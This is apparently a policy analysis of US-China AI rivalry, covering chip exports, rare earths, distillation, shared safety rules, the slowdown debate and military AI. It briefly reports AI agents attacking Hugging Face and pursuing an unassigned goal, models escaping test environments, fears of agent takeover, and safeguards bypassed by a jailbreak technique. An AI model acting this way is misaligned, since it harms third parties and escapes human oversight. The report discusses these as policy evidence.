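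Washington cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, for a maximum of about 750,000 chips, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the limit at up to 100,000 per company, which would raise the maximum to about a million. The number of buyers is also uncertain, since *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the group was growing. These figures come from press reports. In its quarterly filing for the three months to 26 July, Nvidia gives no total and mentions only licences for "small amounts" of H200s.

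Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China fell far short of US approvals. Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent took the first reported deliveries in August. Hopper chips shipped to China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or less than $890 million, according to the company's filing.

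That share rose to about 2.2 per cent in the next quarter, which ended on 25 October. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China that quarter and reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. But on 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and that its forecast included no such sales.

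Nvidia does not publish how many chips it sold. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, its sales in the two quarters come to at most about 130,000 chips, less than a fifth of the 750,000 that Washington reportedly allowed. This estimate is consistent with a Reuters report, carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), that several major internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

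In the same report, two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Beijing was clearly holding chips back, but the size of the stockpile is doubtful. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, several times the licensed sales Nvidia has reported. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the stock as sold, or the sources may have included unfilled orders.

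### What Nvidia has at stake

Even if Chinese companies had bought all 750,000 chips, Nvidia's revenue from them would have been about $19 billion at the assumed price, roughly a sixth of its data-centre revenue for one quarter, so it wanted the sales but did not need them. The programme also began badly. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year for H200s it no longer expected to sell, and it had to absorb the whole 25 per cent tariff because customers would not pay more.

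Nvidia's business in China extends well beyond the H200. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong accounted for $7.9 billion of its revenue in the quarter to July, about 8 per cent of the total, though some of the products may have gone to data centres elsewhere. Licensed Hopper chips can explain only a small part of that revenue. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Filling those orders could bring in nearly twice as much as the entire H200 allowance. Nvidia therefore has more to lose from a general break with either government than from giving up the H200.

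Nvidia also wants developers to keep using its chips. In the filing, it warns that demand for its products could fall if open-source AI models run mainly on competitors' hardware. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If a Chinese lab tuned its model for Huawei's chips, companies in other countries that adopted the model would have a reason to consider those chips too.

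Kress did not explain why the shipments stopped. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive on 12 November amid a scandal involving Megaspeed, the Singapore company Bessent and Lutnick had clashed over. The next day Bessent named the H100 as the president's limit for China. The H200 exceeds that limit because it is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Four days later Nvidia announced the halt. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). now財經's *【對華策略有變？】英偉達停止向中國出貨Hopper晶片 冇交代原因* ("A change in China strategy? Nvidia stops shipping Hopper chips to China, gives no reason") reports that the board is setting up a committee on national security and export controls.

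The timing suggests politics in Washington played a part. But Beijing's limits had already made the business small and unpredictable, and those limits alone might have been reason enough.

### American AI labs: rivals for chips and for customers

Chinese purchases could hurt OpenAI or Anthropic by taking chips they need or by helping a competitor. The effect on chip supply has probably been slight, because Nvidia had surplus H200s even though it reported shortages while moving from Blackwell, its main current generation, to the newer Rubin. A much larger H200 programme would affect supply more, because the H200 uses advanced memory that newer processors also need.

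The labs have more to fear from competition for customers. Better chips would help Alibaba, ByteDance and others train models that they can offer cheaply or give away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for strict chip controls in a January 2025 essay, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the industry with a model trained at low cost.

OpenAI has a reason to be more careful about opposing Nvidia, its main supplier. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in lease and power payments for an Ohio data-centre campus that OpenAI will use. A stakeholder map that treats the American labs as one group would therefore miss important differences between them, even where most of them would benefit from the same policy.

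### Why Beijing held back chips its companies wanted

Chinese companies wanted the H200. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight of the chips, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese alternatives still cannot match the H200 for training, particularly when buyers use it with Nvidia's software.

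The planners' caution makes more sense given the two main uses of AI chips. Training a model takes many powerful chips working closely together for weeks or months. Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier to spread over weaker chips. The technology publication The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. Beijing was thus prepared to import chips for the work that Chinese products did badly, while keeping the work they could already handle for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

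The buyers lose money and time under this policy, so they have little reason to follow it voluntarily. Each company that chooses Nvidia gets a better product today. But if they all choose Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers lose the sales that would pay for better designs, and few programmers learn to write software for Chinese chips. All the buyers would then be in trouble if Washington stopped the supply. No single company can prevent that by buying Huawei's chips on its own, so each leaves the problem to the state.

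Beijing's conditions on the chips it did admit support the same conclusion. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Hong Kong, where the chips were to stay, did not have the electricity to run them.

Pride and suspicion may also have mattered. In July 2025, Lutnick said Washington wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators reportedly found the remark insulting, and they then pressed companies to stop ordering the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The Cyberspace Administration also summoned Nvidia that month over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. These episodes gave officials a reason to refuse American chips, but anger was probably not their only motive, because a year later the government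 let in a limited quantity of H200s for training.

No agency has publicly explained the limits. Neither the planning commission nor the industry ministry replied to questions from Reuters. The commission's interest in computing capacity gave it reasons to want more chips and reasons to want fewer. If it supported the limits, it was accepting slower growth in the short term in exchange for eventual independence.

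The limits also left Washington with less to offer in return for cooperation on AI, since Beijing was already turning away the H200 chips that more licences would have allowed it to buy. Stan notes that, according to US Trade Representative Greer, chip controls did not come up at the May summit.

### The American argument for selling

Lutnick and Huang held different jobs, but both argued for selling AI chips to China. *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) sets out their case alongside Bessent's.

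A Chinese lab that trains its models on Nvidia chips writes its code for Nvidia's software and hires engineers who know it. To switch to Huawei chips, the lab would have to rewrite and retest much of that code, and switching becomes more expensive the longer it stays with Nvidia. The lab's payments also help an American company stay ahead by funding its research and development, on which Nvidia spent $7.1 billion in the quarter to July.

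If Washington blocks the sale, the Chinese lab buys chips from Chinese makers instead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that export controls had been "a failure", because the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95 per cent to 50 per cent while local rivals moved in. Those rivals could later compete with American companies in other countries. In an April 2026 interview, Huang said that China has plenty of energy and can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. On this view, the United States loses a market and a source of pressure on Beijing if it bans sales, and China still gets the computing power it needs.

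Lutnick wanted to keep the best chips in the United States and sell China enough older ones that its developers would stay on American technology. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong.

### The American argument for denial

Bessent's camp judges chip sales by what buyers can do with the chips. It argues that Nvidia's revenue is a bad measure of American strength, because the company can grow richer while its Chinese customers build better models, cyber tools and weapons. Advanced chips are among the few things that Chinese labs need and cannot easily get at home, so selling them helps a competitor with its hardest problem.

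The argument for a ban holds if the ban would make Chinese AI progress slower and more expensive, even without stopping it. If AI increasingly speeds up AI research, a US lead of a few months might also grow by itself, in which case even a short delay would be worth more than several years of chip sales.

Bessent's position is less absolute than this. He named the H100 as the limit, which implied that China could have chips up to that level. Such chips were good enough to train advanced models a few years ago. He and Lutnick disagree about where to set the limit and how much harm a wrong limit would do.

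### Has selling made China dependent?

Dependence gives the seller power only if the seller controls the supply and the buyer cannot end its dependence before the seller uses that power. Neither condition held for the H200. Washington limited sales, but Beijing set a lower limit, which was the binding one. Chinese companies may have been willing to become dependent, but their government was watching for dependence, partly because Lutnick had alerted it to the risk.

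Middlemen weakened American control further. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes. Sellers in China were also offering servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow China to buy, for more than 20 million yuan each. American officials cannot threaten to cut off a supply they do not know about. They also cannot easily take back chips already sold, which keep working in Chinese data centres for years after the last shipment, so any leverage applies only to future chips.

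Some evidence supports Lutnick. The orders for 3 million RTX Pro cards suggest that Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia's products even when the law limits them to weaker ones, and switching costs are a likely reason. These companies do seem to depend on Nvidia, but Washington could turn that dependence into influence over the Chinese government only if they could persuade Beijing to make concessions on their behalf. So far they have not even persuaded it to admit the chips they wanted to buy.

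### Is denial slowing China down?

Denying China AI chips works only if Chinese labs lack good substitutes and cannot rent the same chips abroad. The high prices in China are evidence that substitutes are inadequate, because buyers would not pay triple for an H200 server if a Huawei machine met their needs. But American controls caused only part of the scarcity behind those prices, because Beijing also withheld import permission.

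Chinese chipmakers have been short of capacity as well as quality. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That estimate is old, and output has probably grown since then, but American controls on equipment for making advanced chips slow the construction of new production lines. Huawei cannot supply everyone, which helps to explain why Beijing did not simply ban the H200.

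The RTX Pro orders are also a problem for the strategy of denying China chips. Each card is weaker than an H200, but 3 million of them would add greatly to China's computing power. Companies could use them to run models and save their better chips for training. Shortages also push Chinese engineers to design models that need less computing, a skill they will keep if the shortage ends.

Before November 2026, the largest gap in the policy was renting, which let a Chinese company train a model on chips over the internet without importing any. Oracle's reported deal with Tencent alone involved 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 H200s that Stan says Tencent could buy.

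### The November rule on remote access

Export controls had been based on the chip's physical location. A data-centre company in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia processors and then rent them to a customer in Beijing without the chips entering China. The interim rule that took effect on 19 November ties the licence to the customer as well as the location.

The test is whether a data centre provides "significant" computing power to such customers, so the rule's reach depends heavily on how strictly officials interpret that word. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, so a Chinese group cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

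The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips fall under the AI export controls unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the factory can show that they don't. The new rule gives factories fewer ways to show this. Without that change, a ban on renting Nvidia chips could have encouraged Chinese companies to have chips of their own design made abroad.

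BIS (2026) announced that Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Agencies don't usually credit others for their own regulations. The wording may have been a compliment, or a way for Commerce to distance itself from the rule. Either way, Treasury under Bessent got a major chip rule issued even though it has no formal power over licences.

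Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would be a serious delay, since its competitors release new models every few months. This estimate is the most direct evidence for Bessent's side of the argument.

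The forecast covers only one company, comes from people whose interests are unknown, and assumes a complete loss of access. Moonshot might keep some capacity if Commerce grants licences or if its suppliers stay below the threshold. It could also buy more computing power in China, although Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would want the same chips.

Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia stand to lose Chinese customers, and Nvidia could lose some of the orders that depended on those customers. American-owned operators there fare better because they are exempt from the new country licences, and Huawei gains again. Within three days in November, Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and the US government restricted the main alternative. Chinese labs that had used both now have more reason to ask Beijing for access to any remaining foreign chips, though the shortage also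 strengthens Beijing's case for telling them to buy Chinese ones.

### Rare earths, China's opposing lever

China can also withhold rare earths, which American industry needs. Some of these 17 metals go into the strong, heat-resistant magnets used in car motors, missiles, wind turbines and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply of the metals used in magnets and makes a similar share of the magnets.

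In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China's Commerce Ministry began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The rule affected car makers within weeks. Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week in May because it was short of magnets. Defence contractors had fewer options, because Chinese officials could refuse licences for military use and the contractors could not easily redesign missiles to use different magnets.

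In October 2025, after the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to affiliates of companies already on it, the ministry added five more metals to its export controls. It also claimed authority over foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, copying the American method of controlling foreign products based on what goes into them. The ministry also announced case-by-case reviews of exports for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses.

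Trump and Xi reached a settlement within three weeks. China suspended its October measures for a year but kept its April controls in force, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule. This is the clearest case of the two governments linking chips and minerals in negotiations, and it helps explain the Commerce Department's later caution. An official who adds a Chinese company to the Entity List may be blamed if China responds by restricting minerals and a car factory in Illinois has to close.

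China's rare-earth export controls have also hurt its own magnet makers and the refiners that supply them, as magnet exports fell by about three-quarters in the year to May 2025. Foreign customers began paying for alternatives. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Huang's warning about US chip controls applies to China's controls too, because each cutoff gives customers a reason to fund a competitor.

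China's restrictions on magnets do damage faster than US restrictions on chips. A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, while an AI lab without new chips can keep using the ones it has and falls behind over months or years. This helps China in a short dispute. The United States would do better in a long one, provided new mines and refineries open before Chinese chipmakers catch up.

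## Who gains and who loses from shared rules on AI models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the parameters of their best models private and charge for access. The best-known Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, have published most of theirs as open-weight models. Some American companies, such as Amazon, publish open-weight models too. The same rule would burden each group to a different degree, even if both governments applied it to every developer.

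The table covers four rules the two governments could adopt. Most entries are inferences from how each group makes money and what it already does.

| Shared rule | American closed-model labs | American open-weight developers | Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests before release | Small cost, since they already run such tests; rivals would have to match them | Higher cost, since they must also test versions without safeguards | New tests for weapons risks; more trust from foreign customers |
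| Incident reports | Embarrassment, and clues about what their models can do | Little to report, because they cannot see most use of their models | Exposure to two governments; early warning from American failures |
| Limits on dangerous open-weight models | Almost no cost; fewer cheap competitors | Loss of their best future products, though Chinese rivals would reach the limit first | Loss of a main route to foreign users |
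| Limits on the pace of development | Slower growth, but possibly a longer lead | More time to catch up, or a fixed place behind | More time to catch up, or a fixed second place |

### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models range from about three to seven months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. The estimate is based on benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

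An index from the research group Epoch AI gives a wider gap of about six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, got a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed on 23 April, according to a reply to the forum post *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026). In October Epoch AI also put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the skill that worries Bessent most. Raschka's figure leaves out models that American labs have not released to the public, so the full gap may be larger than three months.

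### What each country already requires before release

The June 2026 executive order on testing new models called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

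The June export-control order against Anthropic supports that description. It covered Fable 5, which the company had released three days earlier, and the more capable Mythos. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander write that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A lab that could suddenly lose its foreign customers has a strong reason to volunteer for testing.

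Outsiders know little about how the framework works. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Chinese officials would find it hard to agree to common tests with a government that does not publish its own.

China's system is compulsory, and its rules are public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess the service's safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration. In guidance published in 2024, the standards committee TC260 tells companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

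Both governments expect developers to test a model before the public uses it. The American process checks for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws, while the Chinese test questions mostly check what a model will say. A shared rule would need a firmer legal basis in the US and more tests of dangerous abilities in China.

Shared rules would also have to deal with unreleased models. The Chinese measures do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, and the American framework is built around release dates, so a lab could use an unreleased model to help build the next one without triggering either.

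### Why tests and incident reports cost some labs more

Testing is cheap for a large lab. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that checking whether a model can hack infrastructure takes staff and computing power, but costs very little compared with a training run. Delay could do more harm. A lab with a three-month lead over a competitor loses a third of it by waiting 30 days for the government. It loses much less if the competitor has to wait too, so American labs have a reason to prefer a shared rule to a purely American one.

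Open-weight developers such as Amazon and Moonshot face a harder test than Anthropic, which can add safeguards to a model after release or switch it off. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do neither, so a serious test has to include versions from which users have removed the safeguards.

Chinese labs have already promised to do some of this work. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They agreed to test their models for serious risks and to be open about what the models can and cannot do.

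Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo on competition with China, reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a test by the Commerce Department's CAISI in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

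Anthropic competes with these labs and chose which evidence to cite. The DeepSeek model also dates from May 2025, and a lab may run tests it does not publish. Still, the memo points to a similar weakness in a newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An independent assessment found that model far less likely than American models to refuse weapons-related requests.

China has people who could run the missing tests. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. DeepSeek or Alibaba would find the lab's methods easier to accept than American ones.

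Incident reports would probably help Chinese labs more than American ones, at least at first. The company with the most capable model tends to run into new failures first, and a lab several months behind could use the reports to prepare for them. The best-known incident so far is American. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has acknowledged similar but less severe incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at his own company.

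A useful report explains how a model got out of its test environment, which also shows competitors what the model can do. American labs would therefore want to report the type of failure but not the details. Chinese labs would also be cautious, because a report to Washington would first pass through a regulator that can punish them.

The developer of an open-weight model may never learn of an incident. A rule would have to put the duty to report on whoever runs the model, such as a cloud company, but a criminal running it on private machines would ignore the rule.

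### Who would pay for a limit on open-weight models

Chinese labs give models away partly to embed them widely in technology at home and abroad, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. A company like Alibaba can then earn money by renting out the computers that run them. They warn that if American negotiators pressed for limits on open models, Beijing would see an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. The Trump administration would also contradict itself, since its AI Action Plan praised open models for their "geostrategic value".

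The security argument for a limit is that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and no government can recall the copies. Anthropic makes this argument about Chinese models in particular in its memo. It is also an argument for restricting products that undercut Anthropic's prices, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University emphasized this competition. The security concern can be valid even if a limit also benefits Anthropic commercially. A government could separate the two by setting the limit at a measured ability to do harm, which would leave cheap but harmless models unrestricted.

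American open-weight developers might lose less from such a limit than they would expect. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind the closed leaders and three months behind Moonshot's Kimi. If the rule banned publishing models above a certain level of capability, Moonshot would reach that level first and Amazon would have some time to catch up, after which neither could publish anything better.

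Chinese interests could also divide. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all Chinese models are open, while Anthropic says Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best ones private. Moonshot still publishes its strongest known model. A Chinese company that started charging for access would, like OpenAI, have a commercial reason to want fewer free competitors.

### The distillation dispute

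In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American labs object when someone does it to their models without permission.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the same complaint in a joint advisory in September. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also say the companies got around the labs' geographic restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", and that the Chinese government was probably aware. In its memo, Anthropic describes thousands of fraudulent accounts and calls the practice "systematic industrial espionage".

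China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique and object to unauthorised access on a very large scale, so the ministry's second point does not answer their complaint. In its reported response, the ministry did not specifically address the resellers. The American legal position also has a gap. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that such attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law does not settle the matter.

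The dispute makes it harder to share test methods because testers and distillers want many of the same things. Both send a model thousands of carefully chosen questions and compare the answers. Safety researchers like to read a model's written reasoning because it may reveal that the model is cheating or hiding something. The agencies list extracting this reasoning among the distillers' advanced tactics. If an American lab gave a Chinese institute enough access to check a model thoroughly, it would also be giving the institute good training material.

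Sharing the tests can be dangerous. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on another, and the answer key to a biology test contains specialist knowledge. Singer therefore wants the two governments to discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts that extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to consult the labs on what it can safely disclose, while keeping the labs' own interests in mind. A lab worried about distillation will probably want very little disclosed.

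Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model. It also included no Chinese institution in the programme that lets about 150 organisations use the model to find flaws in their own systems, though Chinese banks and software companies may have the same flaws.

### The proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet.

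He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, including to training. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
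3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, and to verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed that AI development should slow down, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed in a social media post cited by Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Such agreement commits a company to very little until someone proposes a numerical limit.

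The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, which made it easy for Beijing to criticize. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while seeking to widen the American lead.

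Guo did not say whether China would accept a slowdown without the chip restrictions. His call for the "open and inclusive development of AI" suggests little enthusiasm for one, but no government has publicly offered Beijing such a deal, so it has not had to answer. Trump had already played down calls for the government to step in. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said the day after the essay appeared.

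American critics also pointed to Anthropic's commercial position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was calling for restraint while winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that applies to everyone benefits the leading company, particularly if it makes catching up harder. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead".

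Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of safety. The decision to hold Mythos back from general sale is a good example. The outside evaluators, who have since started work, could also report things the company would prefer to keep quiet. The essay also proposes laws that would bind Anthropic, including risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

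Anthropic's support for audits of its own models is better evidence of its sincerity about safety than anything it says about China. The policies it supports for safety on chips, distillation and open-weight models would also weaken its competitors, so its support for them cannot show whether safety or competition matters more to it.

### How a lead changes the appeal of a limit

Whether a Chinese lab should welcome a slowdown depends on how the two governments design it. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind and both sides improve at the same speed. If the governments ban any model more capable than today's best American one, Chinese labs reach that ceiling in six months and the American lead disappears. If both sides agree to work at half speed, Chinese labs need 12 months to reach today's American level, so the lead, measured in time, doubles.

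American labs should therefore prefer a speed limit and Chinese labs a ceiling. Amodei proposes speed limits in his November essay. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" through trade to get a mutual deal. The threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it would not make permanent second place more attractive.

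Bessent told CNBC in May that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, and that the American lead was why Beijing was interested in guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A country that is behind does have reasons to talk, since it could learn about tests and failures before its own models reach the same level. But the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks stalled, so a lead cannot be enough by itself.

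Anthropic wants a much larger lead for American labs, of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Its memo argues that in a close race, labs release models too early and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would give American labs time to be careful and Washington more influence over safety in China. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to the deadline because Amodei had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. But in the memo, Anthropic expects such systems to have arrived by 2028, which does not rule out an earlier date and so weakens the objection.

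It is harder to see why China would cooperate on safety with a country trying to increase its lead. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in Domino Theory, says the memo does not explain how talks would survive "sharper competitive denial", and expects the memo's accusations of theft to make talks harder. Domino Theory compares his view with two others. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would combine safety talks with tighter chip controls, so that Washington could write the rules it wants and then press China to adopt them. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact.

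The lead also affects whether the United States needs China's agreement. *America First*, a commentary on the slowdown proposal, points out that coordination matters only if China could otherwise overtake the United States. Mo Abu Baker argues that American labs could pause for a month without losing first place. With a lead of three to six months, that seems right, but it is doubtful that they could pause for six months and stay ahead. If Chinese labs rely on American models as heavily as the security agencies allege, they would also slow down when American labs stopped releasing better ones, so a longer pause would be less risky than the size of the lead suggests.

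## What do the armed forces and intelligence services want, and who speaks for them?

The delegation lists from Geneva in 2024 include no defence ministry or intelligence agency, and public accounts of the 2026 meetings don't mention one either. Yet the two governments' most specific statements about limiting AI concern military decisions. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had reached a much broader agreement. The organisations that would have to obey such limits have strong reasons to want AI and to keep quiet about how they use it.

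### What each military wants and fears

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses AI in combat. It began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). American forces have also used AI in their campaigns against Venezuela and Iran. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats this experience as an advantage over China's military, whose plans for AI it calls "clear but untested".

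At the end of May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a reporter that he would like guardrails with China but that "we also wanna maintain an advantage". He called this a "competing tension" (Mitchell 2026, *Hegseth*).

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. For years it has been preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps commanders find targets, direct drones and decide faster than an enemy. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, and simulated battles and decision aids may appeal to its officers partly because they have little combat experience. Party leaders also have reason to be cautious, because a weapon that started a fight without orders from Beijing would weaken the Party's control over its army. Xi's calls for human control therefore probably reflect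 a real concern.

Some of what each military fears can be inferred from the two countries' forces, though neither publishes a list. American planners have to consider large numbers of Chinese drones around Taiwan and AI-assisted attacks on computer networks in the United States. Chinese planners have to consider whether American AI could search satellite images quickly enough to find the mobile launchers that carry part of China's nuclear force. Both also have reason to fear accidents. CNAS's examples are an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target and an autonomous drone ship colliding with one from the other country.

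### Why neither would welcome inspectors

An inspector can count missile silos, but checking that a person approves each strike would require access to the software and the command procedures. That access would show the inspector how the force chooses its targets and how to disrupt it. Engineers could also change the software the day after the inspector left, so that a drone that had needed permission to fire no longer did.

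Inspection would require the Americans to give away details of their lead and the Chinese to show how far behind they were. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, writes that China hesitates to offer the transparency and restraint that arms control depends on. He thinks it appears to be racing for nuclear parity to avoid negotiating from a weaker position. If the PLA thinks about AI the same way, it will not discuss inspection seriously until it has caught up, and by then the Americans may be less interested.

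American sceptics object that any agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China, citing China's poor record on a 2015 deal about cyber theft. CNAS replies that Washington already has principles for military AI, which 54 other countries support, so its diplomats can promote responsible conduct without giving up capabilities. That is a good answer for talks about principles, but a weaker one for talks about limits that must be verified.

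### The intelligence services

America's National Security Agency breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones. China's Ministry of State Security runs foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence, and takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2023 that the security ministry could see those reports.

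US and Chinese intelligence services have mixed feelings about the software flaws that AI models find, because they can either have a flaw repaired or keep it secret and use it against someone else. An agreement to share such discoveries would protect banks and hospitals in both countries, but each service would lose some of its ways into the other country's networks.

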